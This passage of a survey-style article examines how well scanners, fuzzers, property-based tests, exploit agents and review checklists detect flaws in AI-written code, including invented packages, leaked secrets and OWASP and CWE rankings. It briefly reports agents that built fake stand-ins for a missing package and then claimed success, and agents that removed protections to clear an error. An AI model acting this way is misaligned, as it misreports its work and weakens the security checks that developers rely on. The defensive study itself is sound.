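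Human-written compilers have failed the same sort of test. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 bugs over three years, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code. But the 11 bugs in the AI-written compiler were more basic. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found a bug that basic in GCC, a long-established compiler, and remembers perhaps one or two in Clang, which the group began testing very early in its development. The difference may reflect the compilers' ages as much as who wrote them, so a young human-written compiler would be a fairer comparison.

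### Rules as oracles

A web shop has no second implementation to compare with, but it may have requirements in writing. In property-based testing, someone states a rule that should always hold, such as "no user can read a record without permission", and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. The main obstacle to this decades-old method has been finding useful rules, which AI agents can now do.

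*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 25 applications that Claude models had built from product requirements documents. An agent running Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests in two ways. In the requirements-first version, the agent derived rules from the document before opening the code, while in the code-only version it never saw the document.

| | Requirements-first | Code-only |
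|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this version alone | 56 | 43 |

The code-only and requirements-first versions together found 169 candidate bugs, and both caught 70 of them. The difference in their totals is not statistically significant, but they found different types of bug. Nearly half of the bugs that the code-only version alone found involved badly handled input, such as a malformed quantity that crashed a shopping cart. The requirements-first version found more cases where an application didn't do what it was supposed to, such as a follow request that stayed pending after the account became public.

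Few of the bugs concerned access. Of the 99 that only one version found, 11 fell into a category that combines access control, identity and untrusted content. That category also includes other kinds of bugs, such as an application storing a username in a different form from the one it checked. The share of access flaws that the tests caught is unknown, because Shukla and colleagues don't break down the 70 shared bugs and nobody knows how many access flaws the applications contained.

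One of the shared bugs shows why the source of a rule matters. A chat application checked the same permission in two places, once when deciding whether to show a button for removing a member and again when carrying out the removal. For two members of equal rank, the button code denied permission and the removal code granted it. The code-only test detected the disagreement, but its suggested repair would have changed the removal code, which was correct because the requirements let members of equal rank remove each other. Requirements don't help with rules they leave out, such as the branch limit missing from Chaddha and Cao's banking prompt.

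The bug counts are somewhat uncertain because a model decided which failed tests pointed to real bugs. Two of the researchers checked 25 candidates and judged all of them genuine, though they doubted the practical importance of four. Recall has been measured only on human-written Python libraries with planted bugs, where the best agent in *PBT-Bench* (2026) found 83% of the bugs.

Tests based on stated rules don't replace ordinary fuzzers. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent's tests exposed 65 new bugs in ten established programs, and most of the bugs it reported were wrong results that a crash detector would miss. But on compilers, a mature fuzzer found 23 crashes and the agent found four, with none in common. The agent had better checks for correct output, but the fuzzer's inputs reached more of the code.

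### What a web scanner can infer from outside

A web scanner sends prepared attack texts to an application and looks for responses that suggest a flaw. When the open-source scanner ZAP raises an alert, it has the web address, the affected parameter, the text it sent and the evidence in the response, according to ZAP's *Vibe Coding Security Fixes* (2026). This is enough to detect a missing security header or an unsafe cookie setting. It is often enough to detect injection too, because the response may show that the attack text had an effect. *AWE* (2026) says scanners do very well on familiar types of injection but miss flaws that take several steps or an understanding of the context.

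The order page is hard for a scanner to test because a correct response and a leaked one can look identical. A scanner also can't test pages it can't reach.

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, compared scanners with other methods on 12 applications written by Claude Opus 4.8. The applications covered six designs, each written once with security requirements in the prompt and once without. Andročec ran the web scanners ZAP and Nikto, several static analyzers and two dependency scanners, then tested each application by hand. Together, these methods produced 75 confirmed findings, none from the dependency scanners.

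| Found by | Findings |
|---|---|
| Static analyzers only | 28 |
| Web scanners only | 24 |
| Manual testing only | 11 |
| More than one method | 12 |

The web scanners contributed to 33 of the 75 findings (44%), and the other methods missed most of those. But that percentage doesn't account for severity. Of the 75 findings, 48 were configuration problems, many of them minor, such as missing headers. The most serious flaw let an attacker forge login tokens and take over other users' accounts, and only manual testing confirmed it. The most severe automated alert was a false positive from ZAP, which reported SQL injection in code that used parameterized queries.

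The 75 findings include only what these methods found, and one person judged them all, so 44% doesn't measure recall for flaws in general. Invicti, the scanner in Chaddha and Cao's test, found a smaller share of the flaws, all of them minor. In both tests, scanners were most useful for problems that any web application could have.

Scanner vendors can add checks for mistakes that AI models repeat. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the company generated 20,656 applications and found that models often reuse the same secret keys and login details. Invicti's scanner now tries these against the applications it tests. The company did not publish detection rates, and the check can't detect secrets that aren't on its list.

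More people may be relying on these scanners. ZAP ran 9.5 million times in March 2026, up from 7 million in February. ZAP's developers attribute the rise to vibe coding but give no data on who ran the scanner.

### Exploits against code that passed the analyzers

An exploit test carries out an attack and checks whether it succeeded. For the order page, it could log in as one customer, request another's order and report a flaw if the server returns it. This is a good way to detect a missing access check, but somebody has to know the application's rules and write the attack.

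Benchmark designers can prepare exploits in advance because they choose the tasks. In BaxBench, prepared exploits succeeded against about half of the working applications from each model, according to Andročec's summary. In SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 real software tasks, a leading coding agent produced working solutions to 61% of the tasks and secure ones to only 10.5%. These results measure the models, but a developer with a new application has no prepared exploits to run against it.

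Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, had AI agents write the exploits instead. They started with 1,355 Python samples and excluded any that Bandit or Semgrep flagged. One agent read the remaining code and proposed flaws, and another wrote attacks for those flaws and ran them in isolated containers. Both agents worked on each case five times, and a flaw counted as confirmed only if at least three exploit attempts succeeded.

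| Stage | Samples |
|---|---|
| All samples | 1,355 |
| Passed Bandit and Semgrep | 654 |
| At least one proposed flaw | 235 |
| Confirmed exploitable | 83 |
| Confirmed or partially confirmed | 95 |

The agents confirmed an exploitable flaw in 12.69% of the samples that had passed both analyzers, or 14.53% counting partial confirmations. The exploit agent never tested the 419 samples in which the other agent had proposed nothing, and some flaws may have needed network access, which the containers lacked, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because no human expert checked the verdicts.

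Some confirmed flaws belonged to classes that neither analyzer had reported in any of the 1,355 samples:

| Class of flaw | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Weak random number generator (CWE-338) | 15 |
| Weak password hashing (CWE-916) | 9 |
| Outside control of a file name or path (CWE-73) | 6 |
| Resource use without limits (CWE-770) | 6 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 6 |

The zero detections for weak random number generators may be partly due to how the flaws are numbered. Bandit reported insufficiently random values in other samples under CWE-330, a broader class that covers the same mistake, so it can detect some flaws of this kind. The analyzers still flagged none of the 15 samples.

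Confirmation is also weaker evidence for this class than for most. The verifier confirmed every proposed case of CWE-338 and CWE-330, but Pourleyli and colleagues note that it often only had to show that the generator was not cryptographic. Using such a generator is a serious flaw in a program that creates login tokens but harmless in one that shuffles quiz questions. For path traversal, where the agent had to read a file outside the permitted folder, the verifier confirmed 7 of 35 proposed cases. Both agents also used the same small model, gpt-5.4-nano, so the verifier may have shared the proposer's mistakes.

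The overall rate mostly reflects results on RedCode, a collection of risky code for testing AI agents. RedCode samples accounted for 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws, or 88%. The agents confirmed about a third of the flaws proposed for RedCode samples, but only 2 of 37 for SecurityEval, a hand-curated set of security tasks.

Much of the code in the study by Pourleyli and colleagues was not AI-written. The dataset they identify as model-generated, CyberNative, contains 424 deliberately vulnerable samples and accounts for 12 confirmed flaws. They don't report how many of those samples passed the analyzers, so their data give no rate for AI-written code, let alone for code that developers request in ordinary work.

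Exploit testing on this scale is also slow. Bandit and Semgrep scanned all 1,355 samples in 77 seconds, while the agents needed almost 29 hours for the 654 that passed.

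## Invented packages, exposed secrets and unsafe deployment settings

Analyzers, fuzzers and exploit tests mostly examine the code a person or model wrote for an application. The application also contains third-party packages, keys to outside services, and settings that determine what the public can reach. Tools for checking these parts mainly compare text with lists of known problems.

### Looking up a package

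A web shop written in Python might declare its packages in a file like this:

```
Django==4.2.1
requests==2.31.0
```

A dependency scanner reads a project's list of packages and looks up each name and version in its vulnerability database. It does not examine what a package does.

Looking up a package in a vulnerability database works only if the package exists, but a language model can invent a plausible package name. The database returns nothing for an invented name, just as it does for a package with no known vulnerabilities. Checking the registry, the public service from which developers download packages, helps only some of the time.

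| Package in the file | Vulnerability database | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with a published flaw in this version | Match | Exists |
| Real, with no published flaw | Nothing | Exists |
| Invented, and nobody has registered the name | Nothing | Does not exist |
| Invented, but an attacker has registered the name | Nothing until somebody reports it | Exists |

If nobody has registered an invented package name, the installation fails and the developer loses only time. But anyone can register an unclaimed name on PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload, according to Churilov (2026) in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. If an attacker publishes a harmful package under that name, the next installation succeeds and can run the attacker's code. This is called slopsquatting. The term came out of an April 2025 conversation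 about how registries' logs of failed lookups record which missing packages developers try to install, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

Scanners that rely on records of known threats already missed new harmful packages before AI models began inventing package names. Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names, and a new harmful package has no record, whether a person or a model came up with its name. Models add to the problem by suggesting wrong names that may reach many developers.

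### How often models invent packages

The main measurement of invented packages is by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!* They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected the package names and compared them with lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

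Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and no open model was below 13%. The rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

Many of the invented package names recurred, which makes them more useful to an attacker. The researchers took 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43% of the names appeared every time and 39% never reappeared.

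Only 7% of the output contained an installation command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Some developers might ask the same question after hitting an error, but many would not. The 19.7% is therefore not the share of programs that would download an invented package.

Churilov reran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, none of them among the strongest available now. In November he checked the package names against the live registries. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

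| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

The commercial models now invent packages at about the same rate as the best ones did in 2024. The open-weight DeepSeek has caught up with them, but small open models have not. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) measured average rates from 18.4% for a larger Gemma model to 47.9% for a smaller Qwen model.

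The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements instead of asking the models for them. The name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. In Python, for example, `import yaml` correctly loads a package called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such names as inventions, and correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A tool that flagged every unfamiliar import would raise the same false alarms.

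All five models had 104 invented package names in common, so anyone who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations are still rare. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had already removed as malware. Those packages are on record, so a scanner that includes malware reports could flag them.

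An agent that can run commands is more likely to notice that it has invented a package, because trying to install a package that doesn't exist produces an error. How often this works is unknown. Churilov did not test such agents, and Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested two current ones in *YUL* but did not report a count of invented names. An error also doesn't always stop an agent. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents built local stand-ins for a required package that the experimenters had made unobtainable, then reported success.

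Agents seldom add new packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) added one.

### Old versions of real packages

A model's training data has a cutoff date, so the model may specify an outdated version of a real package. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 tasks that each called for a popular package without naming it, and ran each task three times. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent declared the expected package but with a version requirement that excluded the latest release.

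| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals depend heavily on GitHub Actions, which projects use to build, test and publish their software automatically. Without it, the shares fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no installation command that fetches the newest version, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. For Python and JavaScript, they mostly used commands that look up the latest release.

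An old version is not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents chose some old versions deliberately, to stay compatible with older software. A dependency scanner reports an old version only if someone has published a flaw in it.

Agents choose package versions with published flaws somewhat more often than people do. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined the packages that pull requests added or updated in popular GitHub projects. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A fixed version was already available for most of the vulnerable choices. Switching to it required a new major version, which can break existing code, for 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 13% of people's.

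The agents and people may have had different tasks, which could explain part of the gap. Conventional tools are still well suited to detecting this flaw. Singla and colleagues found the cases by looking up package names and versions in a vulnerability database, so a scanner with the same database would have reported every one.

Update bots such as Dependabot can act too late, because they check a package list only after a developer has uploaded it. By then, an agent may have installed and run the old version. Sharma and colleagues built a check, YUL, that consults the registry before the agent can save the list and rejects any package that is missing or out of date. With YUL, 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs and 52 of 54 outdated DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release. In one of the failures, DeepSeek responded that the suggested version did not exist and that an attacker might have planted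 the message.

### How secret scanners recognize a key

A secret scanner searches files for passwords, access keys and other credentials. Some are much easier to recognize than others, as in these invented examples:

```python
PAYMENT_KEY = "shoppay_live_EXAMPLE0000"
DB_PASSWORD = "blue-heron-42"
```

If a payment company starts all its keys with `shoppay_live_`, a scanner can find them with a simple pattern and few false alarms. A database password could be any text, so the scanner has to rely on clues such as the variable's name. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that detectors for particular services found 55.4% of the secrets in new public code on GitHub, and generic detectors found the rest.

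Scanners that look for known key patterns can't recognize a new service's keys until somebody writes a pattern for them. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and says keys from new providers are more likely to get past GitHub's check, which blocks uploads that contain recognized keys. This gap matters for AI-written applications if they use new AI services more than other software does.

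Patterns also miss keys in a disguised or unusual form, and sometimes the code contains no text for them to match. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes add-ons for AI agents that expose keys through plain-English instructions or printed output, which existing detectors do not scan.

Some scanners ignore obvious placeholders to limit false alarms, but a placeholder that nobody replaces is a working password, so these scanners can miss a real secret. Invicti found that models often reuse the same placeholders.

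A scan of the source code can miss a key that the build process exposes in browser code. If the web shop's developer keeps the payment key in a server setting, and the build process copies that setting into the JavaScript sent to visitors, anyone can read the key even though it isn't in the source. Scanning the built files would help, but some keys are meant for browsers. Supabase, for example, issues a key that is safe to publish only if the database's permissions are right, and a scanner can't determine that from the key's format.

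### Secrets in human and AI-written code

In the most quoted comparison, GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the 2025 commits (saved sets of changes) that named Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as human ones for much of the year, so the rate per line may have been similar. By December, its rate per commit had fallen to the human level.

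The 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is also hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and end at 13. A yearly average cannot be higher than the highest month, so GitGuardian may have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently.

By contrast, Mao and colleagues found fewer hard-coded secrets in AI-written code than in matched human code from the same repositories. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched pull requests up to July 2025 for text that resembled credentials and found it in 0.9% of those from five agents and 2.2% of those from people. Claude Code was again the exception, at 3.3%, but that is only about eight of its 241 pull requests, and its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's.

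These results support the claim that Claude Code's changes leaked secrets more often in 2025, at least partly because they were larger. They give no good reason to think that AI-written code in general contains more secrets. All three studies relied on automated searches, so they have the same limitation as alert counts.

Setup guides may also teach both people and models to put secrets in files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and notes that popular guides tell users to put keys there.

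### A package that contained its own source code

Some unsafe deployment settings are easy to detect because they always look the same in code. One example is debug mode, which CodeQL often found switched on in AI-written web applications. Unsafe settings are harder to detect when each file looks reasonable by itself and the danger comes from how the files work together.

That happened to Anthropic on March 31, 2026, when it published version 2.1.88 of its coding agent Claude Code on npm with a 59.8 MB source map. A source map links the compact code a company ships to the original code, which makes errors easier to trace. This one contained all of the original code, about 512,000 lines. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) attributes the leak to a missing or incomplete `.npmignore`, the file that lists what to leave out of a package, and to a known bug in Bun, a tool that runs and builds JavaScript.

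Xie treats the leak as a failure of vibe coding, because Claude Code's lead developer had said the tool wrote all of his contributions. That statement doesn't establish whether the tool wrote the packaging settings, and a person can also forget to exclude a file.

The usual scanners had little to find. The leaked file was a normal product of the build, so a scan of the source code beforehand would have missed it, and a dependency scanner looks for flaws in other people's packages. But npm already had two features that could have prevented the leak. One is a list of the only files a package may include, apart from a few that npm always adds:

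```json
"files": ["cli.js"]
```

A list this narrow would have kept out the source map `cli.js.map`, but one that named a whole folder might have let it in. The other is the command `npm pack --dry-run`, which shows what a package will contain before anyone publishes it. A person could have spotted the 59.8 MB map in the output, and an automatic step could have rejected any package containing a map. Turning source maps off in the build settings would have been less reliable if, as Xie says, Bun could produce them anyway.

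In response, Xie built VibeGuard, a tool that inspects a project just before publication. It covers five categories of flaw, and existing checks can at least partly address most of them.

| Category | Example | Existing check |
|---|---|---|
| Source code in build files | A source map with the original code | Listing the package's contents |
| Configuration drift | An exclusion list that nobody updated for new file types | A list of permitted files |
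| Hard-coded secrets | A real key in place of a placeholder | Secret scanner |
| Supply chain risks | A version range that accepts any future release | Dependency scanner, for known flaws only |
| Poor artifact hygiene | A private key or debug log in the package | Secret scanner on the finished package, for keys |

VibeGuard and YUL apply conflicting rules to supply chain risks. VibeGuard flags open-ended version ranges because they could let in a harmful new release, while YUL accepts them because they let in the latest fixes. An exact version number passes both tools' checks only until the next release.

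Xie tested VibeGuard on eight small, purpose-built projects, seven with planted flaws and one without. It detected all 17 planted combinations of project and category and raised two false alarms, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 89%. It also blocked a replica of the Claude Code package. But Xie designed the tool, the categories and the test projects, so the recall mainly shows that the tool finds the flaws its designer had in mind, and Xie calls it an upper bound. The tests included no real applications and no human-written projects for comparison, so they can't support Xie's claim that these flaws disproportionately affect vibe-coded software. With only one clean project, they also provide very little evidence of how often VibeGuard would block a package that is safe to publish.

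## Review checklists and human reviewers

A human reviewer can ask who should be able to see a customer's order, which no scanner can work out from the code alone. But reviewers have little time, and published lists influence what they look for first. The best known are MITRE's CWE Top 25 and the OWASP Top 10. Both are based largely on flaws already found, so they can omit flaws that the tools miss.

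### How MITRE scores the Top 25

MITRE's CWE Top 25 ranks software weaknesses by how often they cause published vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are. The current edition came out on 11 December 2025, according to a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). It is based on 39,080 CVE records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025).

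For each weakness, let *n* be the number of records that name it as the cause, and *c* the average severity of those records on CVSS, a standard scale that ends at 10. MITRE rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies them:

*F* = (*n* − lowest *n*) / (highest *n* − lowest *n*)

*S* = (*c* − lowest *c*) / (highest *c* − lowest *c*)

score = 100 × *F* × *S*

MITRE's project first published an equation for the list in 2019. *Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021) points out that the equation follows the usual form of a risk matrix, which combines probability with severity.

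Here is an invented example in which the counts run from 1 to 1,001 and the severities from 2 to 10.

| Weakness | Records | Average severity | *F* | *S* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1,001 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| SQL injection | 401 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Missing authorization | 201 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 14 |
| The rarest weakness | 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

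The rarest weakness scores zero however dangerous it is. MITRE argues that the list should not highlight a mistake that developers don't make. But the formula counts only the mistakes that somebody found and published, not all the mistakes that developers make. If better tools had tripled the number of missing authorization cases in the example, to about 601, that weakness would have scored 42, ahead of SQL injection. A weakness that tools detect badly can therefore rank too low on the list that reviewers use to decide what to look for.

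MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. It sits behind cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unwanted request. The ranking formula takes no account of who wrote the code, so the rise can't be attributed to AI-written code on this basis. The method also changed. Earlier editions mapped every record to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, while the 2025 edition used the classes as recorded. Four weaknesses had no rank in earlier years because of the old method, according to MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025).

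The ranking also depends on how people label vulnerabilities. A record labeled only as an access control failure, for example, is not counted under missing authorization. MITRE selected 9,468 records, 24% of the total, whose class looked too general or possibly wrong, and asked the organizations that had published them to check. A language model suggested more exact classes. The organizations responded on 26% of the selected records.

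One CVE record can also cover many applications. The Lovable case has a single CVE number, although Palmer and his colleague found 170 exposed applications.

### Test data and votes in the OWASP Top 10

OWASP counts applications instead of published vulnerabilities. It asked software-testing companies, including Semgrep, Sonar and Veracode, how many applications they had tested each year since 2021 and how many of those had a given CWE at least once. The data covers more than 2.8 million applications and 589 CWEs.

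OWASP counts an application with 4,000 instances of a flaw the same as one with four, because automated tools list every instance, whereas people who test by hand tend to report a flaw once. This stops a repetitive mistake, such as DeepSeek's leftover logging lines, from dominating the data. It also means that an application with 11 open handlers counts no more than an application with one.

OWASP then adds exploitability and impact scores from about 175,000 CVE records, so the ranking doesn't depend only on how common a flaw is. Security misconfiguration ranks second and cryptographic failures rank fourth, although misconfiguration affected fewer applications (3.00% versus 3.80%).

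Only eight of the ten categories come from these data. OWASP acknowledges that the data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically, so it lets practitioners vote two more categories onto the list. The survey covered 221 experts, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. Half of the respondents ranked supply chain failures first, according to the security company Socket. That category had the fewest occurrences in the test data, which OWASP says is because it is hard to test for.

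It's not entirely clear which two categories the vote added. OWASP says the survey put logging and alerting failures on the list, and describes supply chain failures as an overwhelming concern among voters. Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, told longform.social that the survey also put the mishandling of exceptional conditions on the list.

The list's top ten does not include trust in AI-generated code, but its "next steps" section does, as "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')", alongside memory management failures and a lack of application resilience. Tanya Janca, a lead author of the list, says there were no data showing that AI-written code causes significantly more risk than human-written code. She advises developers to read and fully understand AI-written code before committing it.

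In Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), Janca recalls having to argue for the entry because colleagues objected that "literally zero data" in their dataset supported it. They were wary because the community had forced OWASP to redo the 2017 list over suspected vendor influence. They eventually agreed to include the entry for awareness and to state plainly that it lacked data.

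The lack of data is not evidence that AI-written code is safe. OWASP asked contributors for counts by year and by CWE, which don't record whether a person or a model wrote the flawed code. Janca wants companies to share their security incident reports, because these might show whether a developer, an AI assistant or a third-party package introduced the flaw. She expects most companies to refuse, and many don't investigate their incidents.

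### Old data and a changing mix of authors

Both lists are based on past data. OWASP says it can take years before tools test for a newly discovered weakness at scale. Janca describes a three-year cycle for the OWASP list, though its last three editions are dated 2017, 2021 and 2025. MITRE normally publishes its list once a year, but its *News & Events* (2026) contained no announcement of a successor to the 2025 list as of 28 October 2026. By then, the newest records behind the current edition were almost 17 months old.

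Few known cases of AI-written vulnerabilities fall within that edition's window. Georgia Tech's tracker starts in May 2025, one month before the window closes, and counted roughly 18 cases that year. Even if all of them had arrived in that month, they would make up less than 0.05% of MITRE's records. However, the tracker misses unsigned AI-written code.

A simple mixture shows why the delay matters. If a share *s* of the tested applications is AI-written, the flaw appears in

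*p* = (1 − *s*) × *p*(human) + *s* × *p*(AI)

of all applications. Suppose that 10% of human-written applications and 40% of AI-written ones have a certain flaw. When 5% of applications are AI-written, *p* is 11.5%. When half are, it is 25%. Reviewers who rely on a list from the earlier period would be working with less than half the current figure, even if neither people nor models had changed their habits.

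An outdated figure does less harm if the list is still in the right order. The five largest categories in the audit of 200 vibe-coded applications all appear in the OWASP Top 10, and broken access control comes first in both. Authentication failures differ most in rank, at third in the audit and seventh in the OWASP Top 10, so a reviewer who works down OWASP's list until time runs out may never reach them.

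### Is there an item for it?

OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is more specific than a ranking, which identifies the subjects that matter but doesn't show what correct code looks like. Yardeni (2026), a member of the working group behind the standard, describes it in *What's new in ASVS v5* as a set of positive requirements, each stating a property the application should have. Yardeni also lists code review among its uses. Positive requirements are suited to finding missing controls because they specify protections a reviewer can look for.

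According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, version 5.0 of the standard has 17 chapters, including separate ones for authentication, authorization, login tokens and data protection. The table compares some common flaws in AI-written code with the standard's requirements. The last column covers whether a reviewer could apply each requirement to a single change without reading the rest of the application.

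| Flaw | Relevant requirement | Can a reviewer check it in one change? |
|---|---|---|
| SQL or command injection | Parameterized queries, protected system commands | Usually, because the unsafe line is in the change |
| Log injection | Encoding of data before it enters a log | Often, but the logging library may already do it |
| Hard-coded secret | No secrets in source code or build files | Usually, though a key may enter during the build |
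| Debug mode left on | No debug mode in production | Partly, because a server setting may override the code |
| Unlimited login attempts | Controls against password guessing | Partly, because the limit may be in another file |
| Missing access check | Explicit permission for each function and each item of data | Only with knowledge of the access rules and the other routes |
| Invented package | Packages from the expected source | Only by looking the package up elsewhere |

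The standard has a relevant requirement for each of these flaws. The two main authorization requirements are in level 1, the most basic of its three levels, so even a team that aims only for the minimum has to include access checks.

OWASP's older guide for code reviewers begins its authorization checklist with the rule that every entry point should be authorized. Access control has been on the OWASP Top 10 since the first edition in 2003. Yet Jeff Williams, who created that list, told longform.social that "almost nobody tests access control". He describes a typical web application with a hundred endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) and as many as twenty roles. That makes up to 2,000 combinations to check, but most people test with one or two roles. Janca says a friend who tests application interfaces for a living has found a broken authorization check in every one.

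These accounts come from experienced practitioners rather than measurements, but they suggest that few people apply an item that is on everyone's checklist. They also concern software in general, so the gap predates AI-written code.

### When every line in the change passes

Some flaws get past a reviewer who applies the right item conscientiously. In the case of the 11 open handlers, the change that introduced the key check would have looked roughly like this, with plus signs marking new lines:

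```diff
+ app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)
```

The new line follows the rule that every entry point should be authorized. The 11 older handlers break it, but they are not part of the change, so a reviewer who reads only the new lines won't see them. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have to ask which existing handlers also need the new protection.

Reviewers do have an advantage over scanners when a change weakens a protection, as some agents in Deng and colleagues' audit did to get rid of an error. A scanner that examines the finished code can't detect that a check was deleted, but someone reviewing the change can see the deleted line. However, ASVS requirements describe what the code should do, not what a change may have removed, so a reviewer who works through them one by one could concentrate on the new lines and skip the deletions. In these comparisons, the question "What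 did this change remove?" comes closest to being a missing checklist item.

Access rules that nobody wrote down are harder to check. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* advises developers to limit permissions horizontally as well as vertically. An accountant and a sales representative may have the same rank, for example, but neither needs the other's data. Chaddha and Cao's banking application lacked a horizontal limit, so a manager could freeze accounts at other branches. A reviewer using the cheat sheet might well have asked whether managers should be able to do this, but only the bank could have answered. ASVS 5.0 addresses this problem by requiring teams to document their access rules, but someone who builds an application from a few prompts is unlikely to have done so.

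### What people notice, and how much they read

A search found no controlled study that measured how many known flaws people catch when reviewing AI-written code changes. The closest evidence comes from researchers who labeled AI-written programs for other purposes.

Human reviewers agreed with each other far more when the question was narrow. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named class of flaw and nearly always agreed. The experts in the study by Lunghi and colleagues, who judged whether a program was exploitable at all, agreed far less. The two studies also used different programs, so the question may not explain the whole gap. Still, the difference is a reason to prefer specific checklist items to a general instruction to look for security problems.

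Agreement doesn't show that reviewers find everything, because two people who overlook the same flaw also agree. These reviewers were also in an unusual situation, since they knew that the tasks were meant to provoke flaws and had no colleague waiting for approval.

Developers under normal pressure may not look as closely. Hicklen (2025), in *Blind Trust in AI*, reports a survey of 800 software professionals by the business directory Clutch, in which 59% of developers said they use AI-generated code that they don't fully understand. The figure is self-reported rather than based on observed reviews. It also has no counterpart for human-written code, which developers were pasting from web forums long before they had AI assistants.

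Reviewers can miss flaws they know well when there is too much code to read. Janca had an AI model convert 80 training examples to Java for a client and ran out of time to review them all. When the class reached roughly the 64th example, she discovered that the model had replaced her error handling with a general handler that caught every error and printed its technical details on the screen, which can help an attacker. She had helped write the OWASP category on this kind of mistake and recognized it as soon as she saw it, but she had not reviewed that example before the class.

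The effect of length is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. If a reviewer carefully reads *R* lines of a change that has *L* lines, and finds a share *d* of the flaws in the part they read, their recall over the whole change is about

*r* = *d* × *R* / *L*,

provided the flaws are spread evenly. A reviewer with time for 400 lines who finds 60% of the flaws in them has a recall of 60% on a 400-line change. On a change nine times as long, recall falls to less than 7%. Real reviewers can do better by starting with the login and permission code, where the serious flaws are more likely to be.

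In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's typical pull request was roughly nine times longer than a person's. But AI-written changes are not always longer, as the shorter commits in Mao and colleagues' data show. Even when each change is short, a team that produces more of them with the same number of reviewers has less time to review each one.

### Checklists written for AI-written code

Some organizations have published checklists for people who build software with AI. For example, the *Secure Vibe Coding Guide* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tells users to keep passwords and keys out of the code, to prompt the model to use environment variables (settings stored outside the program), and to protect every endpoint with authentication and authorization.

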